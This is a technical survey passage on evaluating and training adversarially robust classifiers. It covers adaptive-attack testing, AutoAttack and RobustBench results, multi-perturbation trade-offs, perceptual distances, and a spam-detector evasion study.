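*On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (2019) gives testers a checklist but warns that its items are "neither necessary nor sufficient". A completely ineffective defence could probably satisfy all of them. It can be hard to decide what counts as an adaptive attack. For example, *Learning to Defend by Learning to Attack* (2018) answers the checklist item by item, and it lists two general-purpose methods as adaptive attacks, alongside one built for its own model.

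Tramèr and colleagues then asked whether better testing habits had solved the problem. By their count, the share of defences tested with adaptive attacks had risen from almost none in 2017 to a third in 2018 and nearly all by 2020. They chose thirteen defences from three leading conferences and substantially reduced the accuracy of every one. These are five of the results, at radii that differ between rows:

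| Defence | Accuracy in the original tests | Accuracy after the new attack |
|---|---|---|
| k-Winners-Take-All, which zeroes all but the largest signals in each layer | 50.0% | 0.16% |
| Networks trained to give diverse predictions | 48% | 0% |
| Networks combined as an error-correcting code | 57% | 5% |
| Mixing the input with other images | 57% | 43.9% |
| A separate detector for each class | 30% | 11% |

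The image-mixing defence included adversarial training, which reached 42.5% by itself, so the mixing had added almost nothing.

At least three of the thirteen papers had no adaptive test. The others had one that was too weak, and several causes recurred:

- The attack left out part of the defence, or spread its effort over parts that hardly mattered. In one defence with four loss terms, only one had a strong influence on the answer.
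- The attack maximized a loss that didn't track success, so even a perfect search could have ended without an error.
- The search used too few steps, a poor step size or an unsuitable method.
- The designers reused an adaptive attack from an earlier defence without changing it to fit their own.
- They combined their defence with adversarial training but trained on examples from a weak attack. The result was often less robust than adversarial training alone.

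Tramèr and colleagues needed no new techniques, and their attacks were simpler than those in the original papers. They conclude that the problem was how people tested the defences. The designers of twelve of the defences confirmed the results.

The failure of all thirteen defences shows that an adaptive test by a defence's own designers, checked by conference reviewers, can be badly wrong. It doesn't show how often published defences fail, because Tramèr and colleagues picked the defences to illustrate different ideas. Designers have little incentive to look for a stronger attack once their own has failed, which is a good reason to have someone else test the defence.

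### AutoAttack

Designing an attack for every defence takes skilled work, and its results depend on who does it. Croce and Hein wanted a test that anyone could run without choosing settings. Their suite, AutoAttack, consists of four attacks:

- **Auto-PGD on cross-entropy.** It starts with steps of twice the radius. At fixed checkpoints it halves the step size if fewer than three quarters of recent steps raised the loss, or if the best loss has stalled, and then continues from the best point so far.
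- **Targeted Auto-PGD.** It uses a rescaled margin loss and searches separately for each of the nine wrong labels with the highest scores.
- **FAB**, short for fast adaptive boundary. It looks for the smallest perturbation that changes the label, again with nine target labels.
- **Square Attack**, the gradient-free method described earlier. It tries up to 5,000 random changes.

The three gradient attacks take 100 steps per run. In its untargeted form, the rescaled loss is

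$$-\frac{z_y - \max_{i\neq y} z_i}{z_{(1)} - z_{(3)}}$$

where $z_{(1)}$ and $z_{(3)}$ are the highest and third-highest scores. If the correct label has a score of 10 and the next two have 7 and 4, the loss is $-3/6 = -0.5$. Multiplying every score by 1,000 leaves it at $-0.5$, so a network can't disable the attack just by becoming more confident.

In a comparison mentioned earlier, fixed-step PGD beat Auto-PGD on five of seven CIFAR networks. But Croce and Hein found that, with cross-entropy, Auto-PGD beat the best of six fixed-step versions on 32 of 43 networks. Most of the exceptions were networks with masked gradients, on which very large steps worked best.

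AutoAttack counts an image as broken if any of the four attacks succeeds. The individual results show why it needs all four:

| CIFAR-10 network | Auto-PGD, cross-entropy | Auto-PGD, targeted | FAB | Square Attack | All four |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mądry and colleagues | 44.75% | 44.28% | 44.75% | 53.10% | 44.04% |
| Level-set training | 79.67% | 41.16% | 40.73% | 47.99% | 40.22% |
| Jacobian regularisation | 2.06% | 0.53% | 58.13% | 71.43% | 0.26% |
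| k-Winners-Take-All | 39.99% | 32.34% | 79.28% | 20.44% | 18.50% |

On the k-Winners-Take-All network, FAB broke no images, and Square Attack did better than either version of Auto-PGD, which is one of the warning signs above. Targeted Auto-PGD was the most reliable of the four attacks. It was never more than 12 points worse than the best single attack on any network.

Croce and Hein ran the AutoAttack suite on 49 networks from published papers. Accuracy under attack was lower than the papers had reported for all but one network, and more than ten percentage points lower for 13 of them. They present AutoAttack as a minimal test for new defences and do not claim that it finds every error.

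A fixed suite of attacks also makes results comparable. *Reducing information dependency does not cause training data privacy* (2026) attributes AutoAttack's popularity to its fixed settings, automatic convergence checks and variety of attacks. Comparisons based on PGD alone can mislead. *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization* (2026) reports accuracy under both PGD and AutoAttack on the same 1,000 ImageNet photographs at a radius of 4/255. For eleven of the networks, accuracy was 2.3 to 6.0 points lower under AutoAttack than under 100-step PGD. One network led another by 2.4 points under PGD but trailed it by 0.7 points, or seven photographs, under AutoAttack, so the reversal rests on a small difference.

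### When the test becomes the target

Any fixed suite has a weakness because developers know in advance what it contains. Tramèr and colleagues observe that, for any given attack, someone can build a defence that stops it without being robust. Developers can also do this by accident, for example by trying fifty designs and keeping the one with the highest AutoAttack score, which partly selects for networks on which AutoAttack fails.

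The suite can also fall short when nobody is trying to exploit its weaknesses. Tramèr and colleagues note that it had been run on four of the thirteen defences they studied and only partly succeeded on two that they broke completely. It can't be applied directly to defences that reject suspicious inputs, because such a defence can succeed without giving the right label.

RobustBench, a public leaderboard of robust image classifiers, partly addresses this problem by listing both each network's accuracy under AutoAttack and the lowest accuracy anyone has demonstrated for it. On 2 April 2026, its CIFAR-10 leaderboard for an $\ell_\infty$ radius of 8/255 listed 98 defended networks. The top network, from *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies* by Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024), scored 73.71% on both measures and 93.68% on unaltered images. Its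 training used 300 million additional synthetic images. The network of Mądry and colleagues ranked 79th, with 44.04%.

Robustness is lower on ImageNet, even though that leaderboard uses a perturbation radius of only 4/255. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) counted 30 robust networks there, which averaged 46.69% accuracy under AutoAttack and 73.12% on unaltered images.

For four of the 98 CIFAR-10 networks, the lowest known accuracy was more than a percentage point below the accuracy under AutoAttack. One of the four combines a robust network with a *neural ODE*, a component that processes its input by solving a differential equation. Its accuracy was 71.28% under AutoAttack and 64.20% once testers added adversarial examples made on the network it was based on. The k-Winners-Take-All network's accuracy fell from 18.50% to 7.40%, mostly because testers restarted Square Attack 30 times.

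The other two use *MeanSparse*, an operation that developers add to a network after adversarial training. A third MeanSparse network appears on RobustBench's CIFAR-100 board, as listed on 3 April 2026. In each case, the board also ranks the original network without the addition:

| Original network | Lowest known accuracy without MeanSparse | With MeanSparse, AutoAttack | With MeanSparse, lowest known |
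|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 1st place | 73.71% | 75.28% | 73.10% |
| CIFAR-10, 4th place | 71.07% | 72.08% | 68.94% |
| CIFAR-100, 1st place | 42.66% | 44.78% | 42.25% |

MeanSparse's apparent improvement to all three networks came from testing with AutoAttack. The lower figures, which erase the whole gain for each network, come from Auto-PGD with a substitute gradient for the added operation, a technique Athalye and colleagues used in 2018. They don't prove that MeanSparse makes networks less robust, because all of these figures are upper bounds and the original networks may not have been attacked as carefully.

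RobustBench has a column for marking AutoAttack results as potentially unreliable. It marks the neural-ODE and k-Winners-Take-All networks but neither of the CIFAR-10 MeanSparse networks, so an unmarked result may still be unreliable. Papers can also cite an AutoAttack figure after it has been corrected. Bunzel, for example, calls the larger MeanSparse network the most robust on CIFAR-10, with 75.28%.

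For most of the 98 networks, the two figures are identical or nearly so. That may mean AutoAttack's estimate is close to their true robust accuracy, or that nobody has tried a stronger attack.

### Counting and reporting the results

Suppose a tester runs three attacks on 100 inputs that a network classifies correctly. The attacks break 10, 20 and 15 inputs. Together they break 38 rather than 45, because some inputs are broken by more than one attack.

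An attacker can try all three attacks on the same input, so an input counts as broken if at least one attack succeeds on it. This is true of 38 of the 100 inputs, which gives a *union success rate* of 38% and means that robust accuracy on the 100 inputs is at most 62%. The strongest attack alone shows only that robust accuracy is at most 80%, and the average success rate of 15% would wrongly suggest that it is 85%.

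The average also makes the network look more robust if the tester adds an attack that never works. A fourth attack of this kind would lower the average success rate to 11.25%, but the union would stay at 38%, because adding an attack can never lower the union.

Athalye and colleagues recommend the same count, taking the best attack for each image before averaging over images. Let $c_a(i)$ be 1 if the network classifies input $i$ correctly under attack $a$, and 0 if it doesn't. For $N$ inputs,

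$$\text{robust accuracy} \;\le\; \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \min_a c_a(i) \;\le\; \min_a \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} c_a(i)$$

In the example, the middle term is 62% and the last is 80%.

Now suppose a solver proves that no allowed perturbation can change the answer on 40 of the inputs. Robust accuracy is then between 40% and 62%, and the 22 inputs that withstood attack but were not proved robust remain unresolved. The gap was much narrower for an MNIST network that Croce and Hein tested, which had been trained to make proofs easier. At a radius of 0.3, its certified accuracy was 93.32% and its accuracy under AutoAttack was 93.96%.

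The range also depends on how the inputs were chosen. If the 100 inputs were the correctly classified part of a test set of 125, the other 25 count as failures by the network, and the range for the whole set becomes 32% to 49.6%. A sample of 100 is also small. If the tester drew the inputs at random, the three attacks would probably fail on between 52% and 71% of all the inputs the network classifies correctly.

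A claim should therefore state the distance measure, the radius, the test inputs and what the attacker knows. Athalye and colleagues give a model sentence that claims 90% accuracy at an $\ell_\infty$ radius of 0.031 against an attacker with full access. That is specific enough for someone to refute, but it covers every possible attack, and failed attacks alone can't support it. For the 100 inputs above, the evidence allows these statements:

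| Evidence | Wording it permits |
|---|---|
| The strongest attack breaks 20 inputs | "Accuracy under this attack is 80%, so robust accuracy is at most 80%." |
| Three attacks together break 38 | "Robust accuracy is at most 62%." |
| An independent adaptive attack breaks no others | "Robust accuracy is at most 62%, and an independent adaptive attack found no further errors." |
| Proofs cover 40, with no attacks run | "Robust accuracy is at least 40%." |
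| Proofs cover 40 and attacks break 38 | "Robust accuracy is between 40% and 62%." |

A valid proof of robustness holds as long as the network doesn't change, but a new attack can lower a robust accuracy figure measured with attacks at any time, so such figures need a date. For example, the leading CIFAR-10 network's robust accuracy was known to be at most 73.71% on 2 April 2026.

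## Changing the kind of perturbation

Even when the inner maximization is solved exactly, adversarial training constrains a network only inside the chosen perturbation set. In the one-input network, lowering the coefficient $b$ from 4 to 1 leaves a margin of at least 0.4 for every $d$ between $-1$ and $1$, so the network is robust throughout that range. Subtracting $10\,\mathrm{ReLU}(d-1)$ from the margin gives a second network with the same margin everywhere in the range. Any training loss or test computed there is therefore the same for both networks, but the second one makes an error at $d=1.05$.

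Robustness to one set of perturbations implies robustness to another only if the second set lies inside the first. If the absolute changes to an image add up to at most 0.3, no pixel changes by more than 0.3, so $\ell_\infty$ robustness at radius 0.3 implies $\ell_1$ robustness at radius 0.3. That $\ell_1$ set is tiny, since turning one black pixel white is a change of 1, and researchers usually test MNIST networks at an $\ell_1$ radius of about 10.

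The obvious remedy is to train on several kinds of perturbation, but Tramèr and Boneh (2019) proved in *Adversarial Training and Robustness for Multiple Perturbations* that in some cases no single classifier can resist them all.

### Mutually exclusive perturbations

Their proof uses an artificial classification task from earlier work by Dimitris Tsipras and colleagues. The label $y$ is $+1$ or $-1$ with equal probability. Each input has one strong feature $x_0$, which equals $y$ with probability $p_0$ and $-y$ otherwise, and $d$ weak features, which are noisy hints:

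$$x_1,\dots,x_d \sim \mathcal{N}(\eta y,\, 1)$$

In an example with $d=10{,}000$, $\eta=0.02$ and $p_0=0.95$, a single weak feature is almost useless because its mean is $0.02y$ and its standard deviation is 1. The sum of all 10,000 has a mean of $200y$ and a standard deviation of 100, so its sign matches $y$ unless the noise exceeds two standard deviations in the opposite direction.

An $\ell_1$ attacker with a budget of 2 can flip the strong feature from 1 to $-1$, but can move the sum of the weak features by at most 2, which hardly matters when the sum has a mean of 200. An $\ell_\infty$ attacker with a budget of 0.04 can't flip the strong feature, but can shift every weak feature by 0.04, which moves the mean of the sum from 200 to $-200$.

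| Classifier | Unaltered inputs | $\ell_1$ budget of 2 | $\ell_\infty$ budget of 0.04 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sign of the sum of weak features | 97.7% | 97.6% | 2.3% |
| Sign of the strong feature | 95.0% | 0% | 95.0% |
| Both, weighted for best accuracy without an attack | 99.2% | 89.5% | 9.8% |

The third classifier adds $2.94\,\mathrm{sgn}(x_0)$ to 0.04 times the sum of the weak features and takes the sign of the total. It does best on unaltered inputs but still fails under the $\ell_\infty$ attack, because it relies mostly on the weak features.

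No other classifier can avoid the problem. Consider an input with label $+1$ after the $\ell_\infty$ attack has shifted its weak features by $-0.04$. Its strong feature still points to $+1$, but its weak features now look like those of the other class. An input with label $-1$ has the same combination of features after the $\ell_1$ attack has flipped its strong feature. The two altered inputs follow the same probability distribution but have opposite labels, so any answer that is right for one is wrong for the other.

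For these two perturbations, every classifier's accuracies therefore add up to exactly 1:

$$\Pr[f(x+r_\infty)=y] + \Pr[f(x+r_1)=y] = 1$$

The perturbation $r_\infty$ shifts each weak feature by $-2\eta y$, and $r_1$ flips the strong feature. The average accuracy is 50%, the same as always predicting $+1$. Worst-case attacks within the same budgets can only lower this accuracy. Tramèr and Boneh call such a pair *mutually exclusive perturbations*.

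They prove a similar result for $\ell_\infty$ changes paired with small rotations and shifts of the image. Here the features form a grid, and the attacker can move the strong feature to any of $N$ positions, where it is hard to tell from the weak ones around it. The average error is then at least $1/2$ minus a term that shrinks like $1/\sqrt{N}$. Shifts of up to three pixels in each direction give $N=49$.

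#### What the toy task proves

The theorem covers every possible classifier, so more data, a larger network or a better search would not change the result. But it applies only to this distribution and these budgets. If the $\ell_\infty$ budget were 0.01 instead of 0.04, the sum of weak features would keep a mean of 100 under the $\ell_\infty$ attack. Its accuracy would be 84.1% under that attack and 97.6% under the $\ell_1$ attack, so one classifier would resist both fairly well.

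Photographs probably don't have mutually exclusive perturbations in this strict sense at the usual radii. In the toy task, nobody could recover the label after the attack, because the altered inputs from the two classes are identical in distribution. A person can still recognise a ship after a small $\ell_\infty$ change or a small rotation, so the image still contains the information needed to resist both. Tramèr and Boneh say that such distributions are much simpler than real data and needn't mean that adversarial examples are inevitable. They suggest that current networks learn superficial statistics that behave somewhat like the weak features.

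The theorem also assumes that the classifier must always answer. A classifier that refused to answer whenever the strong feature and the weak features disagreed would be wrong on at most about 5% of inputs under either attack. But it would refuse about 7% of unaltered inputs and almost all altered ones.

### Training on several attacks at once

To see how strong the trade-off is in practice, Tramèr and Boneh trained networks on MNIST and CIFAR-10 against one kind of perturbation or several. They used two ways of combining attacks $A_1,\dots,A_n$, one for each perturbation set:

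$$\text{"max":}\;\; \max_i L(\theta, A_i(x), y) \qquad\qquad \text{"avg":}\;\; \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^n L(\theta, A_i(x), y)$$

The "max" strategy runs every attack on an image and trains only on the most damaging result. It is meant to defend against an attacker who chooses the most effective kind of perturbation for each image. The "avg" strategy trains on all the results.

Training against $\ell_1$ changes required a better attack than the standard $\ell_1$ version of PGD, which is very slow because it changes only one pixel value per step. An attack called SLIDE instead changes a chosen percentage of the values at each step, picking those where the loss has the steepest slope. When this percentage was fixed, the network overfitted to that version of the attack and wasn't robust in general. Choosing a new percentage at random for each attack solved this. A network can therefore overfit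 to an attack's settings even when the perturbation set stays the same.

For CIFAR-10, with an $\ell_\infty$ radius of 4/255 and an $\ell_1$ radius of about 7.8, the results on 1,000 test images were:

| Training | Unaltered | $\ell_\infty$ attack | $\ell_1$ attacks | Whichever works |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 95.7% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| $\ell_\infty$ only | 92.0% | 71.0% | 16.4% | 16.4% |
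| $\ell_1$ only | 90.8% | 53.4% | 66.2% | 53.1% |
| Both, "avg" | 91.1% | 64.1% | 60.8% | 59.4% |
| Both, "max" | 91.2% | 65.7% | 62.5% | 61.1% |

Robustness carried over much better from $\ell_1$ to $\ell_\infty$ than from $\ell_\infty$ to $\ell_1$, and almost none carried over between $\ell_\infty$ changes and rotations. A network trained on rotations and shifts had 82.5% accuracy under them but 0% under the $\ell_\infty$ attack, while the $\ell_\infty$-trained network had only 8.9% accuracy under rotations and shifts.

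Training on several attacks beat training on any one of them, but cost some robustness. If there were no trade-off and the errors coincided, a single network could match the weaker of two specialists against an attacker who uses both kinds of perturbation. The "max" networks fell short of that target:

| Dataset and perturbations | Best one could hope for | "Max" network | Shortfall |
|---|---|---|---|
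| CIFAR-10, $\ell_\infty$ and $\ell_1$ | 66.2% | 61.1% | 5.1 points |
| CIFAR-10, $\ell_\infty$ and rotations | 71.0% | 65.7% | 5.3 points |
| MNIST, $\ell_\infty$ and rotations | 91.4% | 83.8% | 7.6 points |
| MNIST, $\ell_\infty$, $\ell_1$ and $\ell_2$ | 71.8% | 52.4% | 19.4 points |

In every row but the last, the loss is between 5 and 10 points, which is small compared with the 50-point losses from training on the wrong perturbation.

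The loss of robustness from training on several attacks may be avoidable. The attack that rotates CIFAR-10 images leaves black pixels at the edges, so a simple program could check for them and send each image to the network trained on the matching attack. This would score about 77% on average over the two attacks, against 73.0% for the "avg" network. Tramèr and Boneh note that adversarial training failed to find this easy solution. Their multi-attack networks also reached 100% accuracy on the training data, so the loss of robustness appears on new images, and more training data might reduce it.

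### A network that only seemed robust to three norms

The last row of the table has a different explanation. The MNIST network trained on $\ell_\infty$, $\ell_1$ and $\ell_2$ examples kept between 70% and 76% accuracy under each gradient attack. Tramèr and Boneh also tested attacks that use only the network's predictions. One of these lowered $\ell_2$ accuracy to 59.7%, and accuracy fell to 52.4% when an image counted as correct only if every attack failed on it. That stricter count explains part of the drop, and gradient masking explains the rest.

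The full version of *Adversarial Training and Robustness for Multiple Perturbations* traces the masking to the first layer of the $\ell_\infty$-trained network. Most MNIST pixels are black, with a value of 0, and the network had learned filters of the form

$$\mathrm{ReLU}(\alpha(x-0.3))$$

which output zero until a pixel exceeds 0.3. An $\ell_\infty$ attacker with a radius of 0.3 can never push a black pixel past that threshold, so the filter is a sound defence against the training attack. An $\ell_1$ or $\ell_2$ attacker can push a few pixels far past it. But the slope at 0 is zero, so a gradient attack has no way to tell which pixels to choose.

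The $\ell_\infty$-trained network had 78.1% accuracy under an $\ell_2$ PGD attack but only 14.0% under a gradient-free $\ell_2$ attack. Its accuracy against all the $\ell_2$ attacks together was 11.3%, hardly better than the 8.5% of an undefended network. A tester who had tried only PGD would have concluded that robustness to $\ell_\infty$ attacks largely carried over to $\ell_2$ attacks.

Li, Chen and colleagues (2019), in *On Norm-Agnostic Robustness of Adversarial Training*, used another attack and also found that the apparent transfer of robustness was false. At each step, the attack adds random noise to the current image many times and averages the resulting gradients, which can reveal a slope that the gradient at the image itself does not show. An $\ell_\infty$-trained MNIST network had 92.8% accuracy under $\ell_2$ PGD and 0.0% under this attack. Alternating between $\ell_2$ and $\ell_\infty$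 examples in training raised accuracy under this attack only to 18.3%.

Ensemble adversarial training, which takes some of its examples from other networks, did much better. A network trained this way on only $\ell_\infty$ examples kept 65.8% accuracy under the new $\ell_2$ attack and 88.9% under the attack's $\ell_\infty$ version. This is consistent with the diagnosis of masking, which ensemble training was designed to prevent.

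These results are limited by the $\ell_2$ radius of 4.0, which is large enough that the changes are easy to see. Li and colleagues did not observe the same collapse on CIFAR-10, and Tramèr and Boneh's thresholds depend on MNIST's black backgrounds, which photographs don't have.

### Mixing two kinds of perturbation

An attacker can combine two kinds of perturbation in the same image. Tramèr and Boneh tested attacks that use a fraction $\beta$ of the limit on one kind and $1-\beta$ of the limit on the other, for instance half the permitted rotation and half the permitted $\ell_\infty$ change.

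Against a linear classifier, mixing $\ell_\infty$ and $\ell_1$ changes is no more effective than using the stronger of the two attacks alone. If the full $\ell_\infty$ attack lowers the score by $a$ and the full $\ell_1$ attack lowers it by $b$, a mixture with weight $\beta$ on the $\ell_\infty$ attack lowers it by at most $\beta a + (1-\beta)b$, which never exceeds the larger of $a$ and $b$. This argument does not apply to rotations, because they move features to new positions rather than adding to them. For linear classifiers on a version of the toy task, mixing rotations with $\ell_\infty$ changes is provably stronger than either alone.

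The trained networks followed roughly this pattern:

| "Max" network | Attacker picks one kind per image | Attacker mixes them |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, $\ell_\infty$ and $\ell_1$ | 61.1% | 58.0% |
| CIFAR-10, $\ell_\infty$ and rotations | 65.7% | 56.0% |
| MNIST, $\ell_\infty$ and rotations | 83.8% | 62.6% |

These attackers still had to share one budget between the two kinds of perturbation. An attacker who could use both budgets in full would be even stronger. In the toy task, flipping the strong feature and shifting all the weak ones turns an input of one class into a typical input of the other, so no classifier could defend against this attack. Anyone claiming robustness to several perturbations therefore has to specify whether the attacker may combine them, and by how much.

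### Many attacks on a limited budget

Both the "max" and the "avg" strategy run every attack on every image, so the compute they need grows in proportion to the number of attacks. Running only one attack per training step takes less compute, but requires choosing which attack to run at each step.

*Stabilizing Multi-Attack Adversarial Training via Bandit Optimization* (Wang, Wei and colleagues, 2026) treats this as a *multi-armed bandit* problem, named after a gambler choosing among slot machines with unknown payouts. Its 21 attacks include the usual $\ell_\infty$, $\ell_2$ and $\ell_1$ attacks, as well as fog, snow, blur, image compression and wood-grain textures.

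They first measured how training on one attack affects robustness to the others. Starting from an $\ell_\infty$-robust CIFAR-10 network, they trained it briefly on each attack in turn and recorded the change in accuracy under the others. Training on an $\ell_p$ attack improved accuracy under most of the other attacks, but training on most of the others reduced $\ell_p$ robustness. Summed over all pairs of training and test attacks, the losses in accuracy were larger than the gains.

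They explain the losses with a standard approximation. If a training step of length $s$ follows the gradient for one attack, at an angle $\psi$ to the gradient $G$ of the average loss, the average loss changes by at most about

$$-\|G\|\, s\cos\psi + \tfrac12 \lambda s^2$$

where $\lambda$ measures how sharply the average loss curves. The step is safe if $s$ is below $2\|G\|\cos\psi/\lambda$. With $\|G\|=1$, $\lambda=10$ and an angle of 60°, the limit is 0.1. If the two gradients are more than 90° apart, this gives no safe step length at all. Repeated steps on one attack can therefore undo what the network learned from another.

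Their method, Calibrated Adversarial Sampling (CAS), gives each attack $v$ a reward $R_v$. The reward is higher if recent training on the attack has lowered its own loss quickly, and if the losses under other attacks fell while it was in use. The probability of choosing an attack is proportional to its importance weight times

$$e^{\alpha R_v} + \sqrt{\frac{2\log N}{N_v}}$$

where $N_v$ is the number of times the method has chosen attack $v$, $N$ is the total for all attacks, and $\alpha$ sets how strongly the rewards count. The second term favours neglected attacks. After 1,000 steps, it is about 1.18 for an attack used 10 times and 0.37 for one used 100 times.

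These are the results on CIFAR-10 after ten passes through the data. In the overall figure, the three $\ell_p$ attacks together have half the weight and the other 18 attacks share the rest. The times are averages over three datasets.

| How training uses the 21 attacks | Unaltered | $\ell_p$ attacks | Other attacks | Overall | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before fine-tuning | 82.90% | 31.13% | 35.88% | 33.51% | – |
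| One per step, at random | 84.62% | 53.81% | 49.00% | 51.41% | 2,387 s |
| One per step, CAS | 85.26% | 52.91% | 50.67% | 51.79% | 2,408 s |
| All, averaged | 84.56% | 53.47% | 49.46% | 51.46% | 47,241 s |
| All, with conflicting gradients adjusted | 84.44% | 53.78% | 50.36% | 52.07% | 47,824 s |

Running one attack per step is about twenty times faster than running all of them and loses almost no robustness, even when the attack is chosen at random. Choosing the attack with a bandit instead adds 0.4 points to the overall score, which is about the size of the variation between repeated runs.

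The overall score is an average over attacks, so the share of images classified correctly under all 21 could be much lower. CAS also trained the network on every attack in the suite, so the table contains no evidence about kinds of perturbation it was not trained on.

Another approach is to train a separate copy of the network for each type of perturbation. In *Generalist++* (2025), Wang, Mo and colleagues train one copy on $\ell_\infty$ examples and another on $\ell_2$ examples, and keep a running average of their parameters. They periodically overwrite both copies with that average to keep them from drifting too far apart. They report that this reduces the trade-off between robustness to one norm and robustness to the other. Each copy still needs its own attack at every training step, so the amount of computation again grows with the number of perturbation types.

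### Perceptual distances

Instead of adding one perturbation set after another, a developer could try to define a single set that contains everything a person would overlook. Laidlaw, Singla and Feizi, in *Perceptual Adversarial Robustness* (2020), use a distance called LPIPS for this purpose. It feeds both images into a neural network and compares the signals in its internal layers. In simplified form, with $\varphi(x)$ for the list of those signals after rescaling,

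$$\text{distance}(x,x') = \|\varphi(x)-\varphi(x')\|_2$$

A slight rotation or change of colour can alter thousands of pixel values and still produce similar internal signals, so one perceptual set can include changes that need very different $\ell_p$ radii. Their method, *perceptual adversarial training*, searches this set for damaging images and trains on them. They conclude that the set closely approximates the changes people can't perceive, and that its defences generalise to kinds of attack the developer didn't foresee.

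The idea is attractive because it replaces an arbitrary choice of norm with the property that developers care about. But a neural network computes the distance, and neural networks have adversarial examples. An attacker may find changes that are tiny to a person but have a large LPIPS distance, which would put them outside the set of allowed perturbations. The search also becomes harder, because moving a point back into an $\ell_\infty$ set only requires limiting the change to each pixel, but a perceptual set has no such simple rule.

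Perceptual training can't avoid a real conflict between perturbation types either. If the perceptual set contains two mutually exclusive perturbations, a classifier that fails against one of them also fails against the whole set. Perceptual training also doesn't cover the many practical attacks that are easy to see. For example, a person may still be able to read a road sign in fog, but fog falls outside any set of imperceptible changes.

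### Testing on unfamiliar kinds of change

Testing robustness to unforeseen attacks requires kinds of perturbation that were not used in training. In *Testing Robustness Against Unforeseen Adversaries*, Kang, Sun and colleagues (2019) built such a test for ImageNet classifiers, called ImageNet-UA, and designed four new attacks for it. They found that existing defences gave "little robustness to unforeseen attacks" and that the usual $\ell_\infty$ tests were too narrow. In 2023, Sihui Dai and colleagues introduced MultiRobustBench, a benchmark for robustness to multiple attacks.

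Such a benchmark loses its purpose once developers train on its attacks. CAS takes 17 of its 21 attacks from the framework of Kang and colleagues, so those attacks are no longer unforeseen for a network trained with CAS. Testing that network against unforeseen attacks would require leaving whole families of perturbation out of training, not just individual attacks, because two kinds of blur, for example, may be nearly the same problem.

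Salman, Islam and colleagues (2026), in *Johnny Still Receives Spam SMS*, ran a small experiment of this kind on text messages. They trained BERT, a language model from Google, to detect spam, and then retrained it with altered spam messages added to the training data. One version saw only two kinds of change: inserted letters and invisible characters such as zero-width spaces. Another saw all nine. The figures give the share of altered spam that each version caught, for the seven kinds of change that the first version never saw:

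| Change to the message | No altered training data | Trained on two kinds | Trained on all nine |
|---|---|---|---|
| Added space inside a word | 94.1% | 96.4% | 98.7% |
| Deleted letter | 95.2% | 98.5% | 98.7% |
| Look-alike symbol, such as 0 for o | 96.4% | 99.5% | 99.2% |
| Replaced word | 97.2% | 99.2% | 98.9% |
| Swapped letters | 95.9% | 99.2% | 99.5% |
| Homoglyph, such as a Cyrillic letter for a Latin one | 41.3% | 79.7% | 99.5% |
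| Reordering through hidden control characters | 86.5% | 94.2% | 98.2% |

Salman and colleagues group the first five with inserted letters, and put the last two, reordering and homoglyphs, in a separate family that works through character encoding. The version trained on two kinds trailed the fully trained one by at most 2.3 points within the first family, but by 4.0 points on reordering and 19.8 on homoglyphs. They conclude that adversarial training generalises within a class of changes but not reliably beyond it.

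The large homoglyph gap supports that conclusion, but the rest of the table is weaker evidence than it looks. BERT already caught at least 94% of the spam in the first five rows without any altered training data, so there was little room for a gap. Training on other changes helped most with homoglyphs, where it removed about two thirds of the misses. Robustness therefore carried over to that unfamiliar family, but BERT still missed a fifth of the messages.

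Only two attacks represent the unfamiliar family, and one of them isn't practical because the control characters didn't survive when the researchers sent reordered messages between real phones. The researchers also tested the retrained detectors on altered messages they had generated beforehand, so the figures don't show how the retrained BERT would fare against an attacker who searches for messages that fool it.

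One remedy was to combine BERT with two other detectors and flag a message if any of the three classified it as spam. This caught around 90% of the homoglyph messages but also produced more false alarms. Training on a few homoglyphs would have been simpler, but the developer would have needed to know about them beforehand.

### Learning without knowing the perturbation set

In *Adversarially Robust Learning with Unknown Perturbation Sets*, Montasser, Hanneke and Srebro (2021) study what robustness guarantees are possible when a learning algorithm has no description of the perturbation set and can only query an attacker.

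In their most favourable setting, the algorithm submits a classifier and a labelled example to a perfect attacker, which either confirms that the classifier is robust on that example or returns an allowed perturbation that the classifier misclassifies. They prove that a class of classifiers is robustly learnable in this setting, whatever the perturbation set, if and only if the class is *online learnable*.

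In online learning, examples arrive one at a time, in any order, and the learner predicts each label before seeing the correct one. A class is online learnable if some learner makes at most a fixed number of mistakes whenever the labels follow a classifier in the class. The smallest such number is the *Littlestone dimension*.

For example, suppose the classifiers are 1,024 possible cut-offs on a scale. A learner that predicts with the majority of the remaining cut-offs eliminates at least half of them with each mistake, so it makes at most ten mistakes. If the cut-off can be any real number, an opponent can keep placing the next example between the remaining candidates and force mistakes forever. That class isn't online learnable, even though a cut-off is easy to learn from random examples.

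The link to robustness is that every successful attack counts as a mistake in this game. When some classifier in the class is perfectly robust, a simple algorithm works like this:

1. Go through the training examples and let the perfect attacker test the current classifier on each.
2. If an attack succeeds, give the altered example and its correct label to the online learner, and start again with the updated classifier.
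3. Stop after a complete pass without a successful attack.

The Littlestone dimension limits the number of restarts, so the process must end with a classifier that is robust on every training example. The number of training examples needed for the robustness to extend to new data grows roughly in proportion to the dimension, and the number of calls to the attacker grows roughly with its square.

Real networks easily meet the condition because computers store parameters with limited precision. A network with a million 32-bit parameters belongs to a class of at most $2^{32{,}000{,}000}$ networks, which gives a limit of 32 million mistakes. But nobody could carry out the majority vote, because it would have to run over all those networks. Montasser and colleagues acknowledge that their methods may not be easy to implement yet, and that a perfect attacker is generally intractable even for simple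 perturbation sets.

Trying a perfect attacker for each perturbation set in turn gives a perfect attacker for all the sets together. But multi-attack training with this combined attacker can't guarantee more robustness than the best classifier in the class achieves, and when the perturbations are mutually exclusive, that classifier does no better than guessing.

With an imperfect attacker, such as PGD, the guarantee is much narrower. The algorithm can still ensure that the same attacker will rarely succeed on new inputs, provided that the attacker doesn't learn or adapt, but it can't limit what a stronger attacker would find. Ordinary adversarial training lacks even this guarantee. As Montasser and colleagues point out, nobody has proved that training on PGD examples protects a network from PGD on new inputs.

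"Unknown" therefore means only that the algorithm doesn't need a description of the perturbation set. It still needs an attacker that can search the set, and no such attacker exists for a kind of change that nobody has thought of.

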